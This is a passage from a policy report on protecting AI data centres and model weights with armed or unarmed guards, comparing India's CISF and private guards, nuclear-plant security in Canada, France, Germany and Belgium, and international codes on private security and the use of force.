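A company that cannot get the CISF, or does not want it, can use private guards. The Private Security Agencies (Regulation) Act 2005 requires agencies to get a licence from the state where they work. It bars companies with a foreign majority shareholder or a foreign director from getting one, so an American AI company could not set up its own agency. But the Act seems to regulate only the business of supplying guards, so the company could probably employ guards directly. An agency's guards normally have to be Indian citizens between 18 and 65, and the agency must check their background and train them. The Bureau of Indian Standards' draft standard *Private Security Agencies* puts the workforce in the millions.

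A guard also needs a licence under the Arms Act 1959 to carry a gun. The district magistrate, the senior official in the district, usually issues it after a police report. The Act makes it easiest for a citizen to get a long-barrelled shotgun for protection or sport, and requires a good reason for other guns. Civilians can't normally get automatic weapons.

Because these licences mostly go to individuals, many armed guards own their guns. A typical one is a retired soldier who gets a licence and a double-barrelled shotgun for his own protection, then finds an agency will pay him more for having them. Some institutions, such as banks, hold licences themselves and name the guards who may carry the guns. This is a much better model for a data centre.

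A guard who owns his gun can take it home or to another job, or lend it to someone else. The AI company can't lock it away between shifts without his agreement, and may have no say in how well he maintains it. If his licence is for personal protection, using the gun to guard a building may breach its conditions. The company should check every licence with the office that supposedly issued it. Federal investigators have spent years examining allegations that officials in Jammu and Kashmir issued gun licences in bulk to people who weren't entitled to them.

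| | CISF | Private guards |
|---|---|---|
| Guns | Belong to the force | Often the guard's own shotgun |
| Arresting someone for copying weights | Probably | Not for that crime alone |
| Searches | On suspicion, by members of sufficient rank | With consent, for example as a condition of entry |
| Orders | From CISF officers, under the managing director's general direction unless the government says otherwise | From the agency or the company |
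| Ending the arrangement | Company gives three months' notice; the force only has to inform the company | As the contract provides |

### Do AI data centres have CISF protection?

There seem to be no press reports or official statements about CISF guards at an AI data centre in India, or about a request for them. This is weak evidence that there have been none, because the government does not routinely publish requests and the largest sites are still under construction. The closest known case is the State Bank of India, which paid the CISF for security advice on its data centres in Mumbai, Chennai and Hyderabad, according to Deccan Chronicle. The CISF has offered this consultancy service to private companies since 1999.

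Jamnagar is the most likely place for this to change. Singh reports in *Inside India's AI boom* that Meta plans to lease a 168-megawatt data centre that Reliance is building there. Reliance already has CISF guards at its Jamnagar refinery and knows how to apply for them. The Act also lets the force protect "installations attached" to a site it guards, so Reliance might try to extend the existing deployment, though it is not clear that a data centre would count as attached to an oil refinery. Meta, as the tenant, would have no direct relationship with the force.

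Google's one-gigawatt project at Visakhapatnam, which Mint's *Inside Google's Vizag data centre* describes as a partnership with Adani Enterprises and Bharti Airtel, would have a reasonable case too. The government would want to protect such a large foreign investment, and the home secretary's worry about isolated units would matter less at a site this important.

The CISF does not yet treat data centres as a speciality. It reorganised its command by type of site in late 2026, and the sectors listed in Asianet Newsable's *CISF Partners With Digital India Corporation For Major IT Modernisation* included coal, steel, ports and museums, but not data centres. In *Data centres as strategic assets* (June 2026), Kumar argued that India should classify data centres as strategic assets, partly so that they would get priority protection in a crisis. That status would strengthen an application for CISF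 guards.

The force would also offer limited protection against the kind of attack that damaged Amazon's sites in the Gulf. *CISF to manage drone security for critical infrastructure* (Rout, 2026) reports that the government has put the force in charge of drone security at airports, ports and industrial hubs. This could help against a small drone taking pictures or carrying a grenade. But officials told parliament in 2009 that anti-aircraft guns belong to the armed forces and no paramilitary force has them.

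### Is it a good arrangement?

For an AI company, the CISF's main advantages are its legal powers and its experience with armed guarding. The force trains its members, owns their weapons and can discipline them, and they may not join a union without permission. Millennium Post's *DG* reports that 73 percent of the sites the CISF guarded had no crime in 2025, but the figure comes from the force itself, and similar sites with private guards might have done just as well. Armed police probably deter some attackers, but no study seems to have measured how many.

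The company also gets more say over its guards than a customer of Britain's nuclear police would. By law, the CISF officer in charge of a site works under the "general supervision, direction and control" of its managing director, but directions from the government or the Director General come first. Every member can be required to serve anywhere in India or abroad, and the force also helps with elections, disasters and internal security. In a national emergency, the government might therefore send the guards elsewhere just when the company most wants them.

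Critics can fairly ask why a public force should protect some of the richest companies in the world. The committee wanted companies to pay every cost, including pensions, and feared that some would sack their own guards to save on benefits. Even if companies pay in full, a constable at a data centre can't also be at an airport. The Week's *Centre enhances CISF strength to 2.20L for deployment at new industrial hubs* (2025) put the force's authorised strength at 220,000. The force's Director General said in March 2026 that it had nearly 200,000 personnel, so roughly a tenth of its posts were empty.

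Private clients are not the main cause of that shortage, since the 1,128 guards in the older count were only about one percent of the force. A few AI campuses would not change this much, but agreeing to protect them would make it harder for the government to refuse the next hundred data centres.

The government is responding to the shortage by mixing CISF members with private guards. The Times of India's *In hybrid security model, CISF has to train pvt agencies* (2022) reported that the home minister, Amit Shah, had suggested that the force design a site's security, train private guards and then hand over to them completely. In March 2026, he said the CISF would soon protect private industrial groups in "hybrid mode". In November 2026, Hindustan Times' *CISF deployment at airports to reduce as private security staff take on* (2026) reported that airports would cut CISF numbers and give unarmed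 jobs to private staff. An AI company should ask what "hybrid" means before it signs, because if the CISF eventually leaves, the site will lose the force's guns and powers of arrest.

It is also unclear who would be liable if, say, a CISF constable shot an engineer by mistake. Under the Act, the engineer's family would have only three months to start a case against the constable over anything he did under his official powers, and would have to give a month's notice first. He would escape liability if he proved that he had acted on the orders of a "competent authority". The Act does not define that term, so a court might have to decide whether it includes the company's managing director. The family could also sue the state and the company, and each could blame the other.

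The Act also does not entitle the company to compensation if the guards fail to prevent the theft of its chips. The company should ask for an indemnity against claims over the guards' conduct and insure itself against theft, because the government may refuse to accept either risk.

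## Who stops armed attackers at nuclear plants outside the United States?

Canadian plant operators employ their own armed officers, and in Germany armed private guards hold attackers off until the police arrive. Other countries use state forces. France stations gendarmes at its plants, Britain has the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, and Japan has resident police units. Belgium used soldiers and then replaced them with federal police.

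These are the best-developed arrangements for armed protection at company-run sites. An AI company could copy the planning fairly easily but would find the legal privileges much harder to get.

### What the international recommendations ask for

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes the main guidance, *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), also known as INFCIRC/225/Revision 5. It is written for governments and their regulators. The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) still calls it the international benchmark but warns that new technology has made threats worse since 2011.

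Under the recommendations, the state should pass the necessary laws, appoint a regulator, assess the threat and make sure someone can respond to an attack. The operator has to design, maintain and test the protection and plan for emergencies. Guards patrol, check people and may respond first, but the armed response force can be based off site. A country can therefore follow the recommendations with unarmed guards if armed help will arrive in time.

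Planning starts from a design basis threat, which describes the attackers that a site must be able to defeat. Governments keep these descriptions secret, but an invented example would be six people with rifles, explosives and a van, helped by one employee. The state normally sets the threat because it has the intelligence about possible attackers. The operator has to prepare for that threat, and the state remains responsible for anything worse, such as an air raid.

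AI companies have no guidance this specific. RAND's security levels describe only broad types of attacker, and no government seems to have told an AI company how many gunmen its site should be able to stop.

### Canada: officers on the operator's payroll

Canada's armed nuclear guards date from the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which the nuclear regulator ordered certain sites to provide an immediate on-site armed response (Canada Gazette, 2005). Regulations later made this requirement permanent.

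Canada Gazette's *Nuclear Security Regulations* (2025) replaced those rules on 30 October 2025, although plants already licensed by then follow the old ones for another two years. The new regulations still normally require an armed response force on site, which can be the operator's own officers, or police or soldiers the operator has retained. Together with outside help and the site's other defences, the force must be able to make an "effective intervention", meaning one fast and strong enough to prevent theft and dangerous sabotage.

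The officers must be Canadian citizens or permanent residents. They need certificates of medical, physical and psychological fitness, and a security clearance, which normally involves a credit check and an assessment by the intelligence service. This vetting is far stricter than what ordinary guards undergo in most of the countries described so far.

The 2025 regulations also allow an operator to have no armed force on site. The operator must then have other measures that ensure an effective intervention, and must explain them to the regulator at least 90 days beforehand. It must also have an arrangement with an outside force with enough trained and equipped people. The regulations do not limit outside forces to the police and the military, so a private force could in principle qualify if its members had authority to carry guns.

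The main reason for the change is the cost of guarding small reactors. By the regulator's estimate, an armed officer costs 143,000 Canadian dollars a year, and keeping one post filled around the clock takes about five officers. A small reactor that did without five such posts would save:

5 posts × 5 officers × $143,000 = about $3.6 million a year.

The regulator also puts the one-off saving on walls and sensors at $972,000 per reactor, but its own inputs give $648,000, apparently because it multiplied by the remaining cost instead of the saving. During the consultation, environmental groups and members of the public said that security should not fall below current levels, regardless of a reactor's location. This is a reasonable concern, because a small increase in the risk of an attack is harder to measure than the savings.

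Parliament has passed further amendments to the Government of Canada's *Nuclear Safety and Control Act* (1997) that were not in force in May 2026. Under them, the regulator could make nuclear security officers "peace officers", with police-like powers to check identities, search, arrest and seize things at their own site. The officers would also come under the Criminal Code's rule on fleeing suspects, which can justify shooting a suspect to protect people from imminent or future death or serious injury if no less violent means would prevent the escape. That rule might justify shooting a thief who is escaping with plutonium, but almost certainly not one escaping with model weights.

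The amendments would also let the regulator authorise operators to own guns, including prohibited weapons, despite the Firearms Act. The CNSC consultation paper *DIS-24-04, Future Amendments the Nuclear Security Regulations* (2024) describes this as transferring ownership to the operators, which suggests they don't own all of their guns now. In South Korea, special guards use state-owned guns.

An official told a parliamentary committee that the amendments would bring "better clarity" to an existing scheme, according to openparliament.ca, but they would do more than clarify it. An operator could avoid having its own force only if the regulator approved the alternative, according to *Bill C-21*, a summary by Parliament's library. The 2025 regulations require only notice, so an operator planning to rely on thick walls and outside police may later need approval.

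### France: gendarmes under contract

EDF, the state-owned electricity company, runs France's nuclear power stations. The interior ministry supplies gendarmes to protect the stations under a contract, and EDF pays for the gendarmes. According to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, France had 18 specialised platoons of 38 gendarmes in 2012, or 684 people. If France needs about as many people per post as Canada, each platoon could keep seven or eight on duty at a time.

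France used ministerial orders to create the gendarmerie platoons that guard its nuclear plants. It didn't have to change its gun laws, because gendarmes are already armed agents of the state. *Arrêté portant création du peloton spécialisé de protection de la gendarmerie* (Bulletin officiel des armées, 2009), for example, set up the platoon at Chooz in the Ardennes. France allowed private guards to provide armed surveillance eight years later, in 2017. At some fuel and research sites, however, the operator's own staff are armed.

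The platoon is supposed to have backup against attackers it cannot defeat alone. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the government told the Assemblée nationale that plants had on-site physical protection, backed by specialised counter-terrorist intervention. In 2016 it added a nuclear security command, attached to the gendarmerie, to improve how state forces respond. Theatrum Belli's *Le Commandement spécialisé pour la sécurité nucléaire (CoSSeN) fête ses 5 ans* describes the command's work.

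An AI company might like this model because it would get a permanent armed team without licensing guns or training anyone to use them. But the gendarmes take orders from their own officers. The French state owns EDF and commands the gendarmes, so a foreign company would have much less influence than EDF if it disagreed with them.

### Germany and Belgium

German nuclear law requires operators to protect their sites against attack. Operators rely partly on a site security service, the *Objektsicherungsdienst*, whose members can be armed. Boorberg's *Vorschriftensammlung Sicherheitswirtschaft*, a collection of laws for the security trade, lists separate requirements for this service. Germany closed its last power reactors in April 2023, but its stored spent fuel still needs protection.

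A nuclear site can meet the German Weapons Act's tests of danger and need far more easily than an ordinary warehouse can, so Germany had little need for a special exception to arm nuclear guards. The guards work for the operator or its contractor, and their main job in an attack is to delay the attackers until the police arrive.

In 2021, Germany put more of its nuclear security rules into the Atomic Energy Act. In a draft of that change, the federal environment ministry complained that courts were replacing the authorities' expert judgments with their own, which made sound licensing decisions harder to defend. Secrecy probably adds to this difficulty, because a government that keeps a threat secret can't easily prove in open court that a site can withstand it.

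Belgium had soldiers at its nuclear sites by the time of the Brussels bombings in March 2016. They were a stopgap until a new protection directorate in the federal police replaced them. A 2017 law helped staff the directorate by creating police security agents, who carry guns but have narrower powers than ordinary officers. Belgium thus avoided stationing soldiers at the sites permanently or using fully trained police officers as gate guards. Public sources are less clear about how the government and the operator divide the cost.

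| | Who is armed | Legal route | Who commands them | Who pays | Where they are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Operator's officers, or retained police or soldiers | Nuclear regulations and firearms law | Operator, for its own officers | Operator | On site, unless the operator uses the 2025 exception |
| France | Gendarmes | Ministerial orders and a contract with EDF | Gendarmerie | EDF | At each plant |
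| Germany | Private guards | Nuclear law and the ordinary Weapons Act | Operator or contractor, then the police | Operator | On site; police come from outside |
| Belgium | Federal police | Police legislation | Federal police | Unclear | On site |

### Will anyone arrive in time?

Armed responders, whoever they are, have to arrive before the attackers finish. Once an alarm goes off, the remaining obstacles must delay the attackers for longer than the response takes. Obstacles they passed before the alarm don't count, so a strong fence without a sensor adds very little. Canada's regulations require operators of high-security sites to analyse the routes attackers could take, the response times and how long each barrier would delay attackers, and to support the figures with data.

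Suppose attackers want to wreck a plant's cooling pumps. The fence, the building door and the inner door all have sensors. The times below are invented, but they show how planners do the calculation.

| What the attackers have to do | Time needed | Time left if the alarm goes off at the start of this step |
|---|---|---|
| Get over the fence | 0.5 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Cross open ground | 1 minute | 11.5 minutes |
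| Break through the building door | 3 minutes | 10.5 minutes |
| Break through the inner door | 4 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| Wreck the pumps | 3.5 minutes | 3.5 minutes |

An operator in the alarm room takes one minute to check the cameras and call for help. The on-site team needs another four minutes to get into position, so the response takes five minutes. The team can stop the attackers even if the first alarm comes from the inner door, but it will be too late if nobody notices them until they reach the pumps.

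The camera check takes one minute, and the police then need 20 minutes to reach the site. Even if the fence sensor works perfectly, they will arrive nine minutes after the attackers have finished, so sending more police, or better armed ones, would not help.

Responders must also defeat the attackers after arriving in time. A standard method, associated with Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, multiplies the chance of interrupting the attackers by the chance of defeating them. Interruption depends on detecting the attackers early enough and on the response going to plan.

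Say the fence sensor has an 80 percent chance of detecting the attackers, the building door sensor 70 percent and the inner door sensor 50 percent. The chance that at least one works is:

1 − (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.97.

Now suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the alarm operator and the on-site team respond as planned, and an 80 percent chance that the team then wins. The chance of stopping the attack is:

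0.97 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.70.

Perfect sensors would raise this only from 70 to 72 percent. Improving the team's chance of winning to 90 percent would raise that figure to 79 percent, so this plant should spend money on the team first.

Suppose the operator instead has no armed team and puts a wall in front of the pumps that takes 15 minutes to break through. The attackers now need 27 minutes, and an alarm from any of the three sensors gives the police enough time. If the police have a 95 percent chance of winning, and are as likely as the on-site team to respond as planned, the result is:

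0.97 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.83.

In this example, the plant with unarmed guards and a thick wall does better than the one with an armed team. This is the idea behind Canada's new exception, and the same approach would suit an AI company in a country that won't let it arm guards. But it depends heavily on how quickly the police arrive. If they took 27 minutes instead of 20, they would be too late every time.

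The calculation may also overstate the sensors' reliability, because it assumes that they fail independently, whereas an insider could switch off all three. The chance of winning the fight is even harder to estimate, because people in exercises know that nobody will really shoot them.

Thieves normally have to get out as well as in. *A State's Physical Protection Regime*, a set of training materials on the IAEA recommendations, defines access delay to include the time attackers need to leave, so planners can count that time when they calculate the total delay for a theft.

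### How have these defences performed?

The public learns little from security exercises. Canada's regulations require a drill at least every 30 days and a full exercise with the outside response force every two years. Operators send the results of the full exercise to the regulator, and publishing them would reveal a site's weaknesses to attackers. Organisers gave an unusually frank account of the 2002 exercise at Tokai in Japan, where some guards showed no fighting spirit.

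One of the most serious armed intrusions took place at Pelindaba, a South African nuclear research centre that held weapons-grade uranium. In November 2007, four armed men reportedly got through an electrified fence, shot a worker in the emergency control centre and escaped after about 45 minutes. That would have been ample time for the attackers in the example above. A second group exchanged fire with guards and fled. The first group took no uranium, and its purpose remains unclear.

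Greenpeace activists have repeatedly entered French nuclear plants to show that the plants are vulnerable. In December 2011, several of them got into the Nogent-sur-Seine plant and climbed onto a reactor building. EDF said it had detected them quickly and decided not to use force. The incident shows how hard it can be to work out who an intruder is in the few minutes available. It doesn't prove that the gendarmes would have failed against terrorists, because holding fire against peaceful protesters was the right decision. A month after the break-in, the interior minister signed an agreement with EDF to strengthen security.

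Insiders are a more common danger. Canada Gazette reports that they have committed or helped with almost all known thefts of nuclear material and sabotage of nuclear facilities. In 1992, an insider at Russia's Luch plant stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium over several months. In 1982, a worker smuggled explosives into South Africa's Koeberg plant while it was still under construction. The damage they caused cost about $159 million and delayed the plant's opening by 18 months.

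The clearest example for an AI company is the sabotage of the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium in August 2014. Someone opened a locked valve and drained the turbine's lubricant, wrecking the turbine. Canada Gazette attributes the sabotage to an unknown insider and puts the total loss, including lost power, at $100 million to $200 million.

Belgium does not seem to have had a permanent armed force inside its plants at the time, but one would probably have made no difference. The saboteur had a reason to be there and did not have to break in, so there was no alarm for a response force to answer. Afterwards, the operator added cameras and stopped people from entering some sensitive areas alone, which addresses this kind of sabotage much better than armed guards would.

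Doel also shows a gap in how nuclear rules define sabotage. Under Canada's regulations, an act is sabotage only if it could affect people or the environment through radiation. Wrecking a turbine may not qualify, even if the damage costs $200 million. An AI site has no radioactive material, so nothing a saboteur did there would count as sabotage under this definition.

### How far does the comparison with AI sites go?

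Nuclear plants and AI sites both concentrate something valuable in a few buildings, and thieves can carry the most valuable part by hand. Canada puts two kilograms or more of plutonium in its most protected category, and a storage device holding a model's weights can weigh less than that. An AI company could therefore sensibly use the nuclear method by agreeing on a design basis threat with the host state, measuring how long each barrier delays attackers, and practising with the people who will respond.

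The SL5 draft could also copy an exception from Canada's 2025 regulations, which let police and other emergency workers enter protected areas without a security clearance when their duties require it. The draft's escort rule has no such exception.

The legal comparison is weaker because destroying AI chips usually endangers nobody outside the building. A successful attack on a reactor could kill people or force a city to evacuate, which helps explain why countries with strict gun laws accept armed guards there. That danger also makes lethal force easier to justify, because an officer who shoots a saboteur may be defending people nearby. A government could still decide that an AI site needs armed protection for national security, but it would need a justification other than the risk of radiation.

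AI sites also lack the international law that supports nuclear security. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, as amended in 2005, requires its members to protect nuclear material and facilities. The IAEA recommendations are not binding on their own, but *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*, an Australian government paper, explains that some bilateral agreements make them binding for the material supplied. American export rules, reproduced by FindLaw, require countries that receive nuclear exports to provide protection at least comparable to Revision 5 of the IAEA recommendations.

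The United States could attach a similar public condition to exports of AI chips, in place of the unpublished requirements it set for chip sales to the Gulf. Before a company started building, the host state would then know what it had to provide, but someone would have to write the standard first.

A thief has to carry plutonium out of a nuclear site, whereas model weights can be copied over the internet without anyone passing a guard. The timing rule still applies to data, but the network has to provide the delay. If a model takes up one terabyte and the site's outgoing connection carries 10 gigabits a second, a thief who controls the whole connection needs about 13 minutes to copy it. If the operator limits outgoing traffic to 100 megabits a second, the thief needs about 22 hours. That gives an unarmed engineer time to cut the connection, provided that something raises the alarm.

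## Do international codes give private guards any authority?

International codes give private guards no authority. A guard may carry or fire a gun only if the host state's law allows it. The codes mostly restrict guards, and a security company that follows them may have to tell its guards not to shoot in situations where national law would allow it. The codes can still help an AI company choose between security firms in a country it doesn't know well.

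### The Montreux Document and its three kinds of state

In September 2008, 17 states, including the United States, Britain, China and South Africa, agreed on the Montreux Document, which came from an initiative by Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *The Montreux Document* lists 59 participating states. The document's first part restates what international law already requires when private military and security companies work in armed conflicts. The second part lists 73 good practices for governments. The ICRC's *The Montreux Document* (2009) states that the document is not legally binding and that no state has to adopt any particular good practice.

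The document divides responsibility among the state that hires a security company, the state where its guards work and the company's home state. Suppose an American AI company hires a British security firm to guard a data centre near Johannesburg.

| Role | Who has it here | What the good practices recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Contracting state, which hires the security company directly | Nobody, because the customer is a company | Check the firm's record, put legal standards in the contract and supervise the work |
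| Territorial state, where the guards work | South Africa | License firms or guards, limit their weapons, set rules on force and investigate misconduct |
| Home state, where the firm is based | Britain | Decide which services firms may sell abroad, consider licensing them and help the territorial state monitor them |

The United States has no special role in this example, although the customer is American. It would become the contracting state if the US Army hired the same firm to guard the same building.

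Britain's status as the home state is also uncertain. If the firm is registered in London but its main management is in Dubai, its home state is the United Arab Emirates. If it works through a South African subsidiary, South Africa is arguably both the home state and the territorial state. In any case, Britain has relied on voluntary standards and does not license security firms' work abroad. That leaves most of the responsibility with South Africa, where the regulator is short of inspectors.

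South Africa is not at war, so the parts of the document on the laws of war would not apply to this site. The document's reminders about human rights law would still apply, and governments can choose to use its good practices in peacetime.

Under the laws of war, private guards are normally civilians, whom armed forces may not attack, but they lose that protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. A guard who shot at an Iranian drone at a Gulf data centre in March 2026 might have counted as taking part, especially if military use had made the building a lawful target. He would have risked his legal protection with very little chance of hitting the drone.

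The document's advice to contracting states, which it also offers to companies that hire guards, may be its most useful part for an AI company. It suggests finding out who owns the security firm, asking the firm's previous customers about it, not choosing on price alone, and keeping the right to remove individual guards. South Africa's trouble with security companies' hidden owners shows why checking ownership matters.

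### What security companies promise under the Code

The International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers, first agreed in November 2010, is for companies. The current text, *International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers* (ICoCA, 2024), includes amendments from December 2021. ICoCA, the association that oversees the Code, began work in September 2013, according to *Towards an International Code of Conduct for Private Security Providers* (Buzatu, 2015), an account by someone who led the Code's development.

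The 2010 version was for places where war or disaster had badly weakened the state. The amended version covers security work wherever there is a risk of human rights abuses or harm to civilians, so it could apply to armed guards at an AI site in a stable country. Companies that join make several promises that would matter there:

- **Vetting:** They check whether anyone who will carry a weapon has relevant criminal convictions, a dishonourable discharge or a record of breaking the Code's principles in earlier jobs. Applicants must agree to let the company see their employment records and any available government records.
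- **Weapons:** They train each guard on the type and model of weapon he will carry, and repeat the training regularly. Their policies should cover secure storage, records of who has each weapon, and a count of all ammunition.
- **Incidents:** They investigate every shot outside authorised training, as well as injuries, attacks and crimes. The customer gets a copy of the report.
- **Complaints:** They publish a way for outsiders and staff to complain, investigate promptly and protect people who complain in good faith.
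- **Liability:** They keep enough money or insurance to pay reasonably foreseeable claims for death, injury or damage.

The promise on storage would be hard to keep in India, where many guards own their shotguns.

The promise on incidents has a weakness, because the security company investigates its own guards. It has to send the report to the authorities only if the law requires it. An AI company's contract should therefore let it send its own investigator and see the original camera footage.

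The Code also requires the security company to agree with the customer on its rules for using force. An AI company that is a party to the guard contract therefore has a say in those rules, even if its landlord's contractor handles everything else. A tenant without its own guard contract should ask the landlord for a copy of the rules.

None of this gives guards legal authority. ICoCA states that the Code creates no legal obligations beyond existing law and does not replace the authorities' control. Member companies must get any weapons permits the law requires and may not use illegal weapons. Membership therefore doesn't allow a British firm to bring a pistol to a data centre in Osaka. In France, membership might help the firm persuade a prefect that it trains guards well and stores guns safely, but the firm would still have to show an exceptional risk to life.

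Governments and customers can make the Code binding in other ways. A Swiss law in force since 2015 requires companies that provide security services abroad from Switzerland to sign up to the Code. An AI company could make a breach of the Code a breach of its contract with a security company. It could then dismiss that company for an unjustified shooting without waiting for a criminal trial.

### When do the codes allow a guard to shoot?

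The Code's rule on firearms closely follows the UN Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials, which a UN crime congress adopted in Havana in 1990. The Basic Principles cover police officers, and soldiers or state security forces who exercise police powers. They are not a treaty, though the European Court of Human Rights referred to them in *Nachova* when it applied Article 2.

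| Document | Whose guns it concerns | When they may shoot at someone |
|---|---|---|
| UN Basic Principles | Police and others with police powers | To stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury; to prevent a very serious crime that gravely threatens life; to arrest someone who poses such a danger and resists, or stop him escaping |
| International Code of Conduct | Guards working for companies that have joined | For the first two of those reasons only |
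| Montreux good practices | Private guards, under rules that states should write | When necessary to defend themselves or others |

The Basic Principles add that officers may shoot for these reasons only if less extreme means are not enough. They may kill intentionally only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. Officers should identify themselves and give a clear warning, unless that would be dangerous or pointless. The Code doesn't repeat the rule on warnings, but it requires companies to use the Basic Principles as a minimum basis for training armed guards.

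The Code does not include arrest or preventing escape among its reasons to shoot. If a robber shot a cleaner at the Johannesburg data centre and ran away still holding his gun, the Basic Principles might allow a police officer to shoot him to prevent his escape, provided he remained a grave danger to life. South African law might also allow a private guard to shoot him if there were no other reasonable way to arrest him. The Code would allow the guard to shoot only if the robber was about to hurt someone or commit another crime that gravely threatened life.

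An unarmed thief with a drive full of model weights poses no such threat, so none of these rules allows anyone to shoot him. The Code does let guards catch and hold someone who has committed a crime against property they protect, if national law allows it. They must then hand him over as soon as they can. This is roughly what an AI company should want its guards to do anyway.

The Code is also stricter than Indian law, which can excuse killing a burglar during a night-time break-in. An Indian guard who did that might have a good defence in court, but his employer would have broken its promise to the association unless the burglar had threatened someone's life. The guard wouldn't go to prison for breaking the Code, though he might lose his job.

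If a state formally authorises a member company's guards to help enforce the law, the Code requires them to follow the rules for that state's police, with the Basic Principles as a minimum. This provision might cover Sweden's protective guards and South Korea's special guards. Even then, their powers come from Swedish or Korean statutes, and the Code only limits how they use them.

### How a company gets certified

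Companies can join the association in three ways. Certified Members have passed its certification process, and Transitional Members have promised to do so by a deadline. Affiliates have no deadline, but they must file reports and the association monitors them. The Code forbids companies to claim certification before they have it, but an affiliate can truthfully advertise its link to the association without ever being certified. An AI company should therefore ask which status a bidder has.

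Certification normally starts with an independent firm auditing the company against a recognised standard. The main standard for work on land is ISO 18788, published in 2015. It sets out how a private security company should manage risks, train staff, control weapons and respect human rights. After the audit, the association considers whether the company meets the Code's own requirements. The US Department of Defense requires its private security contractors abroad to follow ISO 18788 or a similar American standard, so a contractor that meets neither can lose business.

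More than 700 companies had signed the Code by 2013, when signing required very little of them. Fewer than 150 joined the association when it opened that September, as membership involved fees and monitoring. Corporate membership has since been in the low hundreds at most, a tiny share of the industry. In many countries, an AI company that insisted on a certified firm would have few or no bidders.

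The association can suspend or expel a company. A Transitional Member that misses its deadline automatically loses its membership, though it may be able to stay as an affiliate. These penalties are mainly commercial, because the association can't revoke a licence or confiscate a gun, but in the Soweto case the police had the power to seize the suspended company's weapons. A customer should therefore require its security company to report any change of status immediately, and check the association's public list itself.

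### Does certification change how guards behave?

There doesn't seem to be a good study comparing unlawful shootings by certified companies with those by similar uncertified ones. Such a study would be difficult because careful companies are probably more likely to seek certification, so even if certified companies had better records, the certificate might not be the reason.

Serious incidents are also rare, so one company's clean record is weak evidence that certification works. Suppose, as an invented example, that uncertified companies have one unlawful shooting a year for every 2,000 armed guards. If certification made no difference, a certified company with 500 armed guards would expect one every four years, but would still have about a 37 percent chance of going four years without any.

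Critics call the system self-regulation, and they are partly right. Geneva Academy's *The International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers* describes the Code as the result of "active collaboration" with members of the industry. Audited companies also generally choose and pay their auditors, so the auditors have a reason to please them. Certification covers a company's systems and policies, which may do little to help a customer predict how a tired guard will act at night.

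But governments and civil society groups share control of the association's board with the companies, and the association can check on guards in the field. Companies therefore face more outside scrutiny than they would under their own codes of ethics, and in some countries probably more than they get from the regulator.

A stronger criticism is that the worst companies never join. Orlando, who reported on the subject for a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, cited the crimes of Russia's Wagner Group in Ukraine and called non-binding frameworks such as the Montreux Document insufficient. He is right that no voluntary code would have restrained Wagner. But a rich American customer can refuse to hire guard companies that won't join, so Wagner is a less relevant example for a company that wants to keep such a customer.

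An AI company should probably treat certification as a reason to consider a security firm and then do its own checks, because it would learn more from them than from the certificate. It could visit another site the firm guards, compare the number of guns with the records, and ask to see recent incident reports.

### What if police or soldiers guard the site?

The Code covers security companies, so it doesn't apply to state forces such as French gendarmes or the UAE's National Guard. The Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights were written partly for companies that such forces guard. The American and British governments agreed on them in 2000 with oil and mining companies and human rights groups, after allegations of abuse by forces that guarded company sites. Most of the companies that belong to the initiative still extract oil, gas or minerals, but an AI company can follow the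 principles without joining.

Under the principles, a company should first assess the risks, including the human rights record of the forces that would protect it. It should then talk regularly to the host government about security. The company should use its influence to keep out anyone credibly implicated in abuses, and to ensure that officers use force only when strictly necessary and in proportion to the threat. If officers use force, the company should expect a report, and injured people should get medical help, including anyone who attacked the site. The company should also report credible allegations of abuse to the authorities and, where appropriate, press for an investigation.

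If an American AI company got guards from India's Central Industrial Security Force, it could ask for the force's rules on firearms before the guards arrived, and agree with the force on how to share information after a shooting. It could also pay for better radios or non-lethal equipment. Under the principles, companies that supply equipment should reduce the risk of its misuse, so the company should record what it gave and why.

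Companies should also encourage host governments to be open about security arrangements, unless safety requires secrecy. The developers of the Gulf's large AI campuses could follow this advice by disclosing which force guards the perimeter, but not when it patrols.

The principles don't let a company give orders to a host state's police, so the company has to rely on influence. A government may ignore its requests if it needs the investment less than the company needs the site. The company will have the most influence before it commits its money, so it should put these points in the agreement with the host state before building starts. Companies have faced lawsuits over what host-state forces did at their sites, so they have a financial reason to ask as well as a moral one.

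### Will there be a treaty?

The United Nations has discussed rules for private military and security companies for more than 15 years without agreeing on a treaty. An earlier working group first met in 2011. The Human Rights Council created the current one in 2017 to draft a framework "without prejudging the nature thereof" (UN Human Rights Council, 2022). This mandate left open whether the framework would legally bind governments.

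At the sixth session in April 2025, delegates were working from a revised fourth draft (ICoCA, 2025). ICoCA's *Current international efforts to regulate private military and security companies* found that they still had no consensus on whether the result should be a treaty or a non-binding text. A fifth draft followed later that year.

Delegates at the seventh session, in April 2026, discussed a revised version of the fifth draft. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, told them that the world needed an effective international framework (speech reposted in Isenberg 2026, *High Commissioner Türk*). The Council last renewed the group's mandate in October 2023, for three years, so the talks can continue only if it renews the mandate again in autumn 2026.

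Two criticisms of the fifth draft and its revision are relevant to AI sites. Geneva Academy's *New Working Paper Identifies Regulatory Gaps in UN Draft Instrument* describes a paper by Nikoloz Mosidze, who found that the draft did too little to stop companies' weapons from reaching other people. He recommended compulsory records and reports on weapons. Such a requirement would fill a gap in South Africa if the authorities enforced it.

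In *PI's recommendations to amend draft instrument on private military and security companies*, Privacy International argues that the revised draft neglects surveillance, which security companies increasingly provide. Guards at an AI site may use cameras, face recognition and access logs far more often than guns. Better rules on who can see the resulting records would protect employees and also the site, since a spy could learn a lot from its engineers' movements.

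Even a binding treaty would probably let each state decide whether guards may carry guns. It might require governments to license security companies and investigate shootings, but Japan could do both and still keep its guards unarmed.

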